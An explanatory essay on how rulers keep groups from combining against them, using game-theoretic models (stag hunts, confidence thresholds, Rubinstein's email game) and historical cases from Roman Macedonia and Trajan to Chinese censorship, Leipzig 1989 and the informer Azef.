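# How rulers keep rival groups from combining against them, and whether advanced AI changes it

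## Why a ruler fears joint action, and how it can be blocked

Divide and rule, also called "divide and conquer" (from the Latin *divide et impera*), is a ruler's practice of keeping groups from joining against him when they would gain by joining. The ruler may be a king, a colonial governor or the head of a party, and the groups may be provinces, classes, faiths, regiments or noble houses. He is usually stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them together. An emperor with fifty thousand soldiers cannot put down a revolt by all twenty million of his subjects, but he can put down a revolt by any one group if the others don't join it.

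*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the classic explanation of why the rest stay at home. If a revolt succeeds, everyone in the province enjoys the lower taxes, including those who didn't fight. One more fighter barely changes the odds, yet he risks his life. Each person therefore has reason to leave the fighting to others, and if enough people reason this way, nobody revolts. Olson thought that small groups escape this collective action problem more easily, and that large ones need to reward or punish individual members. A village or a regiment can often do this because its members know who stayed behind.

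Groups that already have leaders and can each act as a unit often face a different problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In the story, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so neither hunter wants to desert a partner who is going after the stag. Each fears only that the other will desert him and leave him with nothing. In *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, the legal scholar McAdams classes this "assurance" game among the simple coordination games that the better-known prisoners' dilemma obscures.

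### Two groups and one ruler

Suppose a ruler taxes two peoples, one in the hills and one on the coast. If both revolt, he falls and each people gains 6, in arbitrary units. If only one revolts, he crushes the revolt and that people loses 4. A people that stays quiet gets 0, whatever the other does.

Joint revolt and joint obedience are both stable outcomes. If the hill people are certain that the coast will rise, their best choice is to rise too, which gives them 6 instead of 0. If they are certain that the coast will stay home, they should also stay home, since rising alone would give them −4 instead of 0. The coast people face the same choice. Although both peoples prefer the joint revolt, they can remain stuck in obedience for generations.

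Usually neither side is certain. Write *p* for the probability that the hill people give to the coast's joining. Revolt is then worth, on average,

6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

and this reaches 0 when *p* is 0.4. That figure is the confidence threshold: the lowest probability of the other side's joining at which a group is willing to act. Hill people who put the chance at 0.5 expect to gain 1 by revolting, and they rise.

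Now the ruler announces that he will burn the villages of any people that revolts alone, so a people that does so loses 14. The sum becomes 20*p* − 14, and the threshold rises to 0.7. The hill people's opinion of the coast hasn't changed, but they now stay home. As long as the threat works, the ruler burns nothing and pays only for the soldiers who make it believable.

He could instead pay each people 2 for staying quiet. Revolt must then be worth at least 2 on average, which requires a *p* of at least 0.6. This costs more than the threat, because he must pay in every peaceful year. But a payment of more than 6 raises the threshold above 1, so revolt isn't worthwhile even for a people certain that it won't revolt alone. A harsher penalty for lone revolt can't raise the threshold to 1, because a people with that certainty doesn't expect to suffer the penalty. In general, with a gain *G* from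 joint revolt, a loss *L* from a lone one and a payment *b* for quiet, the threshold is (*L* + *b*)/(*G* + *L*).

Finally, the ruler can lower *p* without changing the payoffs. Suppose the ruler uses a forged letter to convince the hill people that the coast's leaders are negotiating with the palace. Their estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which is below the unchanged threshold, so they stay home.

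| The ruler's move | Both revolt | Revolt alone | Stay quiet | Threshold | Hill people's estimate | Do they rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harsher penalty | +6 | −14 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| Payment for quiet | +6 | −4 | +2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Distrust | +6 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |

The ruler has to do this to only one of the two peoples. Once the coast people learn that the hill people will not rise, they see no chance of a joint revolt and stay home without being bribed or threatened. This is why models in which a ruler bribes groups often have him favour one group and rob the other.

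### Knowing, promising and guessing who is next

The estimate *p* depends on more than how angry the coast people are, because they are also estimating whether the hill people will revolt. Suppose travellers have privately told each people that the other is furious and ready to revolt. The coast people don't know whether the hill people have heard about the coast's anger, and they put the chance at 0.3. If the hill people haven't heard, they won't revolt, so the coast people decide not to revolt either. The hill people can work this out, so neither people revolts, even though each knows that the other wants to.

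A speech to both peoples in a market square removes the difficulty, because everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. What was said becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe uses this idea to explain why public ceremonies matter so much to authority. Common knowledge also explains why a ruler might tolerate much private grumbling but still send cavalry against a peaceful crowd.

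Even if each group knows exactly what the other wants, one may fear what the other will do after they win. Suppose the coast people are more numerous and could seize the spoils once the ruler is gone, leaving the hill people with a loss of 2 instead of the gain of 6 they had hoped for. If the hill people think this is as likely as not, joint victory is worth only 2 to them on average, and their threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. The coast's leaders can promise to share fairly, and may mean it, but the hill people will still doubt that they will keep the promise after the victory. This is the commitment problem, the inability to make a promise believable because the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

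The commitment problem can also arise before the fighting starts. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) studied a game in which a leader who takes from both groups leaves them in a stag hunt. If he takes from one and gives the other a share, the favoured group has no material reason to resist, and its promise to do so is "not credible". Rulers also have a commitment problem. A ruler who pays subjects to stay quiet in a dangerous year will gain by stopping once the danger has passed, and subjects who foresee this will not value the offer at its full value of 2.

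All these difficulties concern partners who know they have a common enemy. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) considers a group that isn't sure it has one. In the paper's model, an attacker strikes one victim, who decides whether to fight. A bystander sees that decision and then chooses whether to help. Che, Huang and Lim chose this order to remove the fear of rising alone. If the bystander knew it was next, it would join, and the victim, expecting help, would fight.

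Some invented numbers illustrate the model. A group loses 10 if it is conquered and another 2 if it fights. The attacker beats a lone victim nine times in ten, but beats two groups together only three times in ten. The victim therefore loses 11 on average if it fights alone, 10 if it surrenders, and 5 if the bystander joins it. The bystander also loses 5 on average by joining. By staying out, it expects to lose 10 times the probability that it will be attacked next, so it joins only if it thinks that probability is at least one half. Che and colleagues call this minimum probability the bystander's belief threshold. (It concerns fear of being next, unlike the confidence threshold above, which concerns trust in a partner.) If the bystander thinks the probability is lower, it stays out, and the victim sees this and surrenders.

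The more an attack costs the attacker, in money or reputation, the easier it can become to divide the opposition. A costly attack suggests that the attacker had an unusual reason to choose that victim, so the bystander learns less about its own danger. If the attacker's possible gains are spread evenly over the range the model allows, the bystander's chance of being next is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the cost of an attack as a share of the largest possible gain from one victim. At a cost of 0.2 the chance is about 0.67, and the bystander in the example joins. At 0.5 it is about 0.33, and staying out becomes reasonable. The theory is new and simplifies the attacker, but the pattern is familiar. Mátyás Rákosi, the communist leader of Hungary, used the term "salami tactics" for removing his opponents slice by slice while those who remained could hope that he had finished.

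### The ruler's levers

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010), a law and economics paper, is the most careful attempt to sort these methods. It criticizes the use of the maxim in "a loose or undertheorized way" and treats it as a label for a family of related mechanisms. It analyzes these mechanisms in two games, the stag hunt and the indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, and adds a third party who doesn't play but loses if the players cooperate. Here, that third party is the ruler. The strategies the paper examines for him include sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties.

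In the example of the hills and the coast, penalties and bribes raise the threshold by changing the payoffs. Sabotaging communication removes true information, which keeps the estimate low or stops a shared wish from becoming common knowledge. Spreading distrust also keeps the estimate low, by adding false information. Bribes can also work in sequence. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) analyses schemes in which whoever makes the offers ranks the recipients and secures their acceptance one by one in that order.

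In a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so confidence in the partner doesn't help. Cooperation can survive only if the players expect to meet again and can punish a cheat. Suppose two provinces keep a pact of mutual aid worth 2 a year to each. A province that takes help and gives none gains 5 that year, but the pact then ends and both get 0 from then on. If *r* is the chance each year that the two will still be dealing with each other the next, keeping the pact is worth 2/(1 − *r*) in total, which is more than 5 when *r* is above 0.6.

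A ruler who adds a reward of 3 for betrayal raises the temptation to 8 and the required *r* to 0.75. He can also lower the actual *r*. For example, he could reduce it from 0.7 to 0.5 by moving provincial leaders around so that they seldom deal with the same people twice, and the pact would fail without a bribe. Sabotaging communication does different damage here than in the stag hunt, because a province that cannot see whether its partner kept the pact may let a betrayal pass or punish an innocent ally.

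The forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt, and that it usually has several good outcomes which favour different players. Partners who cannot agree on one of them may end up punishing each other for ever. A quarrel over shares can thus prevent an alliance that both sides want. Repetition also lets the ruler punish past resistance. In the experiments of Cason and Mui, leaders later targeted favoured players who had sided with a victim.

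### The maxim from tyrants to Madison

The idea of dividing one's enemies is much older than the Latin phrase. Tacitus, writing about the German tribes at the end of the first century, prayed that if they could not love Rome, they would at least go on hating each other. The origin of *divide et impera* is uncertain, though writers have credited it to Philip II of Macedon without firm evidence. The phrase reached English around 1600, and the jurist Edward Coke soon quoted it to reject it, telling the Lords and Commons that they would be invincible if they were inseparable.

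The best-known philosophical condemnation of *divide et impera* (divide and rule) is in an appendix to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*. Kant lists the maxim as the last of three "sophisms" of the unprincipled politician, after seizing power first and justifying it later, and denying one's guilt. A politician who follows it at home turns the privileged men who chose him as chief against one another, then sets them against the people and promises the people greater freedom. Abroad, he stirs up conflict among states and conquers them one after another while seeming to protect the weaker.

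Kant adds that these maxims no longer fool anybody, because everyone knows them. That knowledge would help against the forged letter, but division doesn't always depend on deception. The hill people facing a penalty of 14 can understand exactly what the ruler is doing and still stay home, because at an estimate of 0.5 staying home is the right choice. Elsewhere in the appendix, Kant comes close to explaining why when he says that no individual in a group can produce a common will out of many separate wills.

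Eight years before Kant's essay, James Madison, one of the chief framers of the United States Constitution, defended the same maxim as a way to protect minorities. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 24 October 1787, he argues that prudence, concern for reputation and religion all fail to restrain a majority that has a common interest in oppressing a minority. His remedy is a large society, where people split into so many interests and parties that "the requisite concert" is less likely to form. He concludes that *divide et impera*, "the reprobated axiom of tyranny", is, under certain qualifications, the only just way to administer a republic.

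He limits the doctrine to a sphere "of a mean extent". An oppressive majority can combine too easily in a country that is too small, but citizens of a country that is too large may find it too hard to combine in defence against their own government. In the worked example, distance lowers every group's estimate of every other group, whether the groups want to rob a minority or remove a tyrant. Posner and colleagues also discuss conditions under which dividing people raises social welfare. One of their applications is antitrust law, where few people object if the authorities turn the members of a price-fixing cartel against each other.

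### When the label fits

People use the phrase "divide and conquer" loosely. *Divide and conquer!*, a blog post announcing the Posner paper, collected a few weeks of news stories in which Republicans divided and conquered the American public, Chrysler and GM their dealerships, and interior designers small rooms. The post raised the possibility that the words had become "an all-purpose term of abuse". The phrase stays useful if it is limited to cases where the groups would gain by combining, the ruler acts to stop them, and they fail to combine because of what he does.

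The test of gain excludes groups whose interests really conflict. A minority that expects worse treatment from its neighbours than from the king loses nothing by refusing to rise with them, and his protection benefits the minority even though it also suits him. The gain must be measured as it stood before the ruler intervened. Otherwise, a bribe of 7 could cancel a group's gain from joining the others and make it look as if they had never had a shared interest.

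Purpose is harder to establish. A governor who closes a mountain road to save money may cut two provinces off from each other without thinking about revolt. The effect on the provinces' confidence is the same as if he had planned it, but calling this divide and rule would stretch the term to cover anything that keeps subjects apart. Motives are often mixed, and letters, orders and budgets are the natural evidence for them.

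The remaining test is whether the ruler's action makes the difference. It separates divide and rule from merely ruling a population that was already divided. Imagine that the hills and the coast have feuded for centuries, and each puts the probability that the other would join a revolt at 0.1. If the threshold for rising is 0.4, neither would have risen anyway, so the ruler's threats, bribes and forged letters don't explain his survival. Suppose instead that the feud is dying down and the estimate would have reached 0.5 within a generation, but the ruler spends money to keep the feud going. In that case he is dividing them, even though he did not start the feud.

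Much of the argument over imperial policy towards subject peoples depends on which of these two situations the empire was in. The archives seldom settle this, because a governor's dispatch may show that he wanted the two peoples apart, but not how far they would have trusted each other if he had left them alone.

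## Keeping groups from meeting and communicating

How far two peoples would trust each other depends partly on whether they have ever been able to compare grievances. A ruler who closes clubs, breaks up crowds and stops travellers can keep groups from combining against him without improving their opinion of him, as long as he keeps each group from learning what the others think.

A speech in the market square could make a town's anger common knowledge. If a ruler closes the square, a family can still sound out a neighbour in private, at some risk, but the neighbour doesn't know whom else the family has asked. After hundreds of these conversations, every family might know that the town is angry without knowing whether the others know it too. Each family then expects the others to stay home, so it stays home as well.

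Secret messages help less than one might expect, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Suppose the hill and coast peoples again face the harsher penalty that put the confidence threshold at 0.7. The hill people are ready to revolt, but the coast people don't know it and will stay home unless they hear from them. The hill people send a messenger, the coast people send one back to confirm, and the hill people confirm the confirmation. The ruler's patrols catch one messenger in ten, and the exchange continues until they catch one.

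If the hill people send their first message and hear nothing back, either the patrols caught their messenger (a chance of 0.1), or the messenger arrived and the patrols caught the man bringing the reply (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the coast people received the message is therefore 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. That is below 0.7, so the hill people stay home.

If the coast people got the message, replied, and heard nothing more, the same calculation gives a 0.47 chance that their reply arrived. They know that the hill people won't move without a reply, so they stay home too. The argument repeats however many messages get through, so patrols that catch only one messenger in ten are enough to prevent the revolt, though they wouldn't be at the original threshold of 0.4. The two peoples would do better to agree beforehand that nobody replies, because the hill people could then send a single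 message and be 0.9 sure that the coast people would join them, but they would have to meet to agree on that.

Most real conspirators would probably act after two or three confirmations rather than reason through endless layers of them. Still, a ruler who cannot stop every letter has good reason to focus on stopping meetings.

### The tyrant's list

In Book V of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle lists the traditional ways of preserving a tyranny, many of which he credits to Periander of Corinth and to the Persians. The tyrant bans common meals, clubs, education and literary gatherings. He does all he can to keep people from knowing one another, because "acquaintance begets mutual confidence". He also makes the city's residents spend their time in public at his gates, where he can see them, and sends out spies so that people are afraid to speak their minds.

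The ban on common meals is easier to understand in light of Sparta, where men ate in fixed messes and fought beside the same companions, so a dining club was already close to a military unit. Aristotle also claims more generally that nobody overthrows a tyrant until people begin to have confidence in one another, which is close to the modern theory.

Some of Aristotle's examples are weaker. He counts the pyramids of Egypt and the temple of Olympian Zeus at Athens among the works that rulers built to keep their subjects busy and poor, but he infers this motive from the size of the buildings. In the same chapter, he says a tyrant can also survive by the opposite method, in which he keeps public accounts, improves the city and behaves as much like a king as he can, instead of relying on bans.

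### Macedonia in four pieces

Rome applied the policy to all of Macedonia after defeating Perseus, its last king, in 168 BC. The next year, the Roman general Aemilius Paulus summoned ten men from every city to Amphipolis to hear the settlement. Livy gives the terms in *The History of Rome*. The Macedonians would be free, keep their own laws and pay half their old tribute. But Rome would divide their country into four districts, with separate councils at Amphipolis, Thessalonica, Pella and Pelagonia. Nobody could marry across district borders, or own land or a house in more than one district. The Senate had already abolished the national council. Paulus also ordered the king's courtiers, generals and officials to go to Italy with their children over fifteen, on pain of death.

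The bans on marriage and property worked more slowly than the loss of the council. A man with estates in two districts travels between them and hears what people are saying in both. A marriage across the border gives two families a reason to visit. These landowners and families can also vouch for people in one district to people in the other. After a generation or two without new ties, few people would still be trusted in more than one district.

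Livy reports that the Macedonians felt their country had been torn apart like an animal whose limbs needed one another. He thought they were mistaken, since each district could support itself. The districts may have had the farms and harbours they needed, but a self-sufficient district also has fewer reasons to deal with its neighbours.

He gives the Senate's own explanation of its motive, that a demagogue might have used the national council to turn a reasonable liberty into a dangerous one. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in a chapter reposted on the website Ellopos, says more bluntly that the Senate had resolved to keep the danger from Macedonia from recurring. The case meets the tests for divide and rule better than most, because the Macedonians had lived under one king until Rome divided them.

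Rome's division of Macedonia into four districts lasted less than twenty years. In 149 BC a pretender named Andriscus, who claimed to be King Perseus's son, invaded with Thracian help, took the country and destroyed a Roman legion. Rome beat him the following year and then put Macedonia under a governor. Andriscus had raised his first troops outside the four districts, where the Roman rules didn't apply. People in all four districts could also rally to his royal name without a council to organize them.

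### A wheel without a rim

The political scientist Alexander Motyl, in *Imperial Ends* (2001), compares an empire to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim. Each province deals with the capital but has few dealings with the other provinces. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, add that the centre rules through intermediaries and has a different bargain with each periphery. Independent states that fear a strong power can ally against it, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Nexon and Wright argue that in imperial relations, divide and rule takes the place of balancing.

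An emperor with 20 provinces needs 20 links to connect them all to the capital, while connecting every province directly to every other would take another 20 × 19/2 = 190. If most of those 190 links are missing, a governor's letter to a distant colleague has to pass through the capital. Separate bargains with each province make it even harder for them to combine, because a province that owes grain and one that owes cavalry have no single demand to make together.

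A network that routes communication between neighbours through a distant centre doesn't by itself prove that rulers planned to keep them apart. For years after independence, a telephone call from Ghana to neighbouring Ivory Coast could go through London and Paris, because the colonial powers had built the lines to connect their colonies to Europe.

An empire whose provinces are connected only through the capital is vulnerable to trouble there. All the provinces watch the capital, so news of a lost war or a disputed succession reaches them at about the same time, and each can assume that the others have heard it. Provinces can also form direct links with each other when the centre loosens its control. On 23 August 1989, the independence movements of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania brought out more than a million people, who held hands along a road from Tallinn through Riga to Vilnius, forming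 a chain visible to the participants as well as to Moscow.

### Firemen, newspapers and universities

Rulers also apply this policy to associations within a single city. In about 110, Pliny was governing Bithynia, in what is now north-western Turkey, when a fire in the city of Nicomedia destroyed many houses and two public buildings. The city had no pumps or buckets, and Pliny complained that the inhabitants had stood by and watched. He asked the emperor whether he might form a company of about 150 firemen. He promised to admit only genuine craftsmen and said that such a small group would be easy to monitor.

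In *Letter 10034*, Trajan refused Pliny's request to form a fire brigade of 150 men. He wrote that factions had troubled the cities of the province, and that people who join together for any purpose and under any name soon turn into a political club. He told Pliny to supply firefighting equipment instead, encourage property owners to use it, and get help from bystanders if necessary.

Trajan didn't suppress every association. Marie Roux, in her commentary for *Pliny the Younger Letters*, treats his refusal to allow a fire brigade in Nicomedia as a response to local disorder. Caesar and Augustus had dissolved many associations but spared the old ones, and Augustus also spared those he considered legitimate. Many clubs kept meeting in Bithynia during Trajan's reign, and he let the free city of Amisos keep a charitable society. Roux also notes that Pliny's edict against political clubs led local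 Christians to give up their common meals. Aristotle had listed banning common meals among the methods of tyrants some four centuries earlier.

Nicomedia remained exposed to fire. Men who turn out when called and already know who leads them are useful in a revolt as well as a fire, so the emperor couldn't have a fire company without risking a revolt. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs generalised this trade-off in *Development and Democracy* (2005). They call political rights, civil liberties, a free press and accessible higher education "coordination goods", because people need them to organise against a government. Ordinary public goods such as roads, clinics and primary schools also help the economy, but they do much less for an opposition. By this definition, a fire company is a coordination good but a pump is not.

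Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Autocrats tended to restrict coordination goods, which help opponents organize, while supplying other public goods, and they could often do so without stopping economic growth. Autocratic governments that allowed a free press and civil liberties were about 15 to 20 percent less likely to survive another year. Some of that association may run the other way, because a ruler who is already losing power may be unable to keep newspapers closed.

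### What Chinese censors removed

A censor can make a similar distinction between sentences. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether Chinese censors did. In the first half of 2011, their software copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The main sample contained 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game. They analysed 127,283 of these posts, chosen at random.

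The study compared two theories of what the censors wanted. If they wanted to protect the state's reputation, they would remove criticism of it. If they wanted to prevent collective action, they would remove posts about events that might bring people together, whether the posts attacked the government or praised it.

The second theory fitted much better. Even scathing criticism of leaders didn't make a post more likely to be removed. During protests and similar events, though, the censors removed supportive and critical posts alike. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives an example from April 2011, when the police arrested Ai Weiwei. Posts about him multiplied and removals rose sharply, whereas another burst of posts brought no such increase. The censors also censored a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do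 with the government but had sent crowds to the shops after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Tracking which posts disappear misses anything that automatic filters stop before publication. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote the posts themselves. According to the study's project page at PDEL, a research laboratory in San Diego, assistants opened 200 accounts at 100 sites and submitted 1,200 original posts, with the type of post assigned to each account at random. King and colleagues also set up their own social media site and hired Chinese firms to install the usual censorship software. As before, posts about events with potential for collective action disappeared much more often, and criticism alone made little difference.

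These studies describe the early 2010s, and their account of even that period is disputed. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argued that much of the criticism that survived censorship concerned policies on which the government had asked for public comment. Censors have also widened their targets since then. In September 2025 the Chinese internet regulator began a two-month campaign whose targets included excessively pessimistic posts, such as claims that hard work is useless, even though such posts do not organise people.

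Some of the newer filtering is regional. In *A Wall Behind a Wall* (2025), the computer scientist Mingshi Wu and colleagues found that Henan province had its own filter on traffic leaving the province, which at times blocked ten times as many websites as the national system. Henan officials had already shown an interest in keeping people apart. In 2022, after bank depositors planned a protest in the provincial capital, officials used the COVID health app to give more than a thousand depositors a red code, which barred them from travelling. But the filter blocked websites so indiscriminately that its purpose is hard to infer.

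Censorship has not cut Chinese cities off from one another either. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion microblog posts to measure communication between cities. They found that protests and strikes spread between cities that communicated on the platform, even from one kind of grievance to another. Hardly any posts explicitly helped to organise these events, so news of a strike elsewhere was apparently enough to encourage people.

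Local protests over wages and housing remain common in China, but they seldom join up, and censorship may be part of the reason. They did join up briefly in November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Ürümqi. People in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the COVID lockdowns. The sheets had no words for censors to delete, but everybody understood the message.

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

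East Germany's communist government controlled the press, banned independent associations and had one of the densest networks of informers in the world. But it did not stop St Nicholas Church in Leipzig from holding prayers for peace every Monday at five o'clock, as the church had done since 1982. Anyone in the city who wanted to protest knew when and where to find others who did, so nobody had to call a meeting. In September 1989, people leaving the church and others waiting outside began to march.

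| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000–25,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 |
| 6 November | 400,000 |

Estimates differ considerably, and the last figures may be too high for a city of about half a million. The government still collapsed. Its long-time leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

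The economist Timur Kuran explained how quickly open opposition can spread in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who dislike a regime often pretend to support it, and each has a private threshold, the share of the population that must be in open opposition before he will join. Kuran imagines ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do, which makes the opposition 10 percent. Nobody joins him, because everyone else has a threshold of at least 20 percent.

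If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, perhaps after a bad experience at the tax office, she joins the first, and the opposition reaches 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have joined. The day before, an observer could not have told this society from the one in which her threshold stayed at 20. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the revolution, in which 76 percent of East Germans said it had taken them completely by surprise.

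In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political economist Susanne Lohmann puts more weight on what people learned from the crowds. Each citizen had some private experience of how bad the regime was, and turnout pooled these experiences. The public learned little from dissidents who would have marched anyway, but a great deal when more ordinary-looking people turned out than anyone had expected. People also learn from a disappointing turnout, so a movement can lose momentum as well as gain it. This helps Lohmann explain why the Leipzig demonstrations rose and fell through five cycles between 1989 and 1991, which is harder to do with fixed thresholds.

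Neither theory can explain what happened in Leipzig without events elsewhere. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving, and Mikhail Gorbachev showed no wish to send Soviet tanks. On 9 October several thousand armed police and soldiers stood ready in the city, but nobody ordered them to attack. If someone had, the 70,000 protesters might have learned that demonstrating was still too dangerous.

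West German television broadcasts reached most of East Germany but not the area around Dresden. The political scientist Holger Kern (2011) found no sign that protest spread faster where people could watch the broadcasts.

A bigger crowd doesn't always attract more people. Before a protest march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students about their plans, then told some of them how many of their fellow students intended to go. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to attend. As Olson would have predicted, they left the work to others. But the Hong Kong march was a legal annual event, and more marchers added little to anyone's safety. In Leipzig, where the police could beat or arrest a small crowd, each additional marcher made it safer for others to join.

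### When telephones matter

Mobile phones let people communicate without meeting in a church or market square, and they spread across Africa within about a decade. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared mobile coverage with protests in each square from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies might have built first in rich or restless places, which would make phones appear to have a larger effect on protest than they did. To account for this, the economists used differences in lightning between places, because lightning damages equipment and slowed the spread of coverage for reasons unrelated to politics.

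Mobile phone coverage increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less income to lose by taking a day off, but it made little difference in good years. Surveys of individuals suggested two reasons. People with coverage responded more strongly to bad economic conditions, presumably because they heard more about them. They also responded more strongly to whether others around them were protesting, as expected in a stag hunt. Phones therefore make it easier to find out whether others will join, but they are of little use to people who have no wish to revolt.

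Rulers have shut off phone and internet service to keep people from organizing, which can backfire. On 28 January 2011, the Egyptian government cut mobile service and nearly all internet access during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protest in Cairo then spread to more parts of the city. People who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves and talked to whoever they met.

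Nepal's government made a similar mistake in September 2025, when it blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with it. Within days, young people who were already angry about corruption filled the streets of Kathmandu. Police killed 19 protesters on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban had cut off millions of users at once, and each knew the others had lost service too.

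## Making rivals distrust one another

A ruler who fears that a shutdown could anger people may instead let them meet and talk, but make them unsure whom they can trust. If one guest at a dinner might report the others, nobody says what he thinks of the king. Informers, provocateurs, forged letters and rumours all exploit this uncertainty.

### How large a plot can grow

Suppose a secret circle invites a man to join, and a single informer could betray all its members. He thinks each member has a 5 percent chance of being an informer, independently of the others. If the circle has ten members, the chance that all of them are loyal is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If it has 30, the chance is about 0.21.

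| Members | Clean if 1% inform | Clean if 5% inform | Clean if 10% inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

If the recruit, like the hill people, has a threshold of 0.4, he will join a plot with up to 17 others. If harsher punishment raises his threshold to 0.7, he will join no more than six. Six people may be able to kill a king, but they are too few to hold his capital afterward.

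People recruit friends they have known for years rather than a random sample, which makes real circles safer than the table suggests. But the police also choose where to place their informers. If they can place them anywhere, they can have one in every circle of 30 by recruiting only one person in 30.

Conspirators can limit the damage by splitting into cells. If 30 people form six cells of five, and each knows only his own cell, an informer can usually betray just four others. But someone has to carry messages between the cells, and he can betray far more. The members also no longer know how many people are on their side, which makes each less confident that the others will act.

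The recruit acts on his own estimate of 5 percent, so he stays away from the circle of 30 even if none of its members is an informer. A ruler who only wants to prevent plots may therefore gain by letting people think he has more informers than he does, while one who wants to catch plotters has reason to hide them.

An informer can also become a provocateur, who proposes plans, preferably violent ones. These plans give the police grounds for arrests and frighten away moderate supporters. They also cast the most suspicion on the loyal members who are most willing to act. Suppose that 50 of a movement's 1,000 members are informers, and that 60 percent of the informers but only 10 percent of the loyal members propose raiding an armoury. That makes 30 informers and 95 loyal members, so anyone who proposes a raid has a 24 percent chance of being an informer, compared with 5 percent for a member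 chosen at random.

### Kautilya and the confederacies

The *Arthashastra* is a Sanskrit treatise on statecraft. Tradition ascribes it to Kautilya, chief minister of the first Maurya emperor around 300 BC, though most scholars now date it some centuries later. Book 11 covers confederacies, which in northern India were often clans governed by an assembly of chiefs. Kautilya values a confederacy's friendship above an army or any other ally, because its unity makes it hard to defeat. He advises a king to win over friendly confederacies with gifts and to break up hostile ones by setting their leaders at odds.

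The king's agents start with existing jealousies, telling one chief that another is slandering him. Agents posing as teachers turn disputes about learning, gambling or sport into feuds. Others praise the lesser chiefs in taverns, or introduce a beautiful woman to one leader and then pass her to another. If the two men quarrel, an agent kills one of them and blames the rival. In every dispute the king supports the weaker party with men and money, so that a faction that might have had to settle can keep quarrelling.

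Kautilya names the Licchavis and the Vajjis among the confederacies. A Buddhist commentary tells how Vassakara, a minister of the king of Magadha, brought them down by making their chiefs distrust one another. He pretended to be in disgrace and took refuge with the Licchavi chiefs. Then he would take one chief aside and ask him something trivial, such as whether people ploughed with a pair of oxen. When the others asked what the minister had wanted, the chief told them, but they didn't believe the minister would ask such a thing in private. After three years of this, the chiefs no longer came when they heard the drum that summoned them to arms.

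The commentator wrote many centuries after the supposed events, so the story is better evidence of what people thought would work than of what happened. Vassakara needed only a private conversation with the chief, not a forged letter or a false accusation, because the others couldn't check what the two had discussed.

### The informer who led the assassins

Yevno Azef began selling information to the Tsarist police in 1893, as a student in Germany. In 1903 he became head of the Combat Organisation, which carried out assassinations for Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party. Its members killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, in 1904 and the Tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei, in 1905, while the police were still paying Azef. He kept both the police and the party satisfied by betraying comrades while continuing to organise killings.

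In 1905 an anonymous letter from inside the police named two traitors in the party, Azef and Nikolai Tatarov. Party members killed Tatarov but kept trusting Azef. When the journalist Vladimir Burtsev accused Azef again in 1908, the party summoned Burtsev to answer for it before a court of honour. Azef fled only after Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police department, confirmed the charge.

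Azef's record was his best defence, since his comrades couldn't believe that the police would let their own man kill a minister. They also knew that the police spread false accusations to discredit revolutionaries. Suppose that members of the movement of 1,000 with 50 informers accuse 20 of the informers and, by mistake, 19 loyal members. About half of the accusations are right. If the police arrange false accusations against another 171 loyal members, less than a tenth are right. The false accusations ruin innocent people and protect the real informers, because members learn to ignore accusations.

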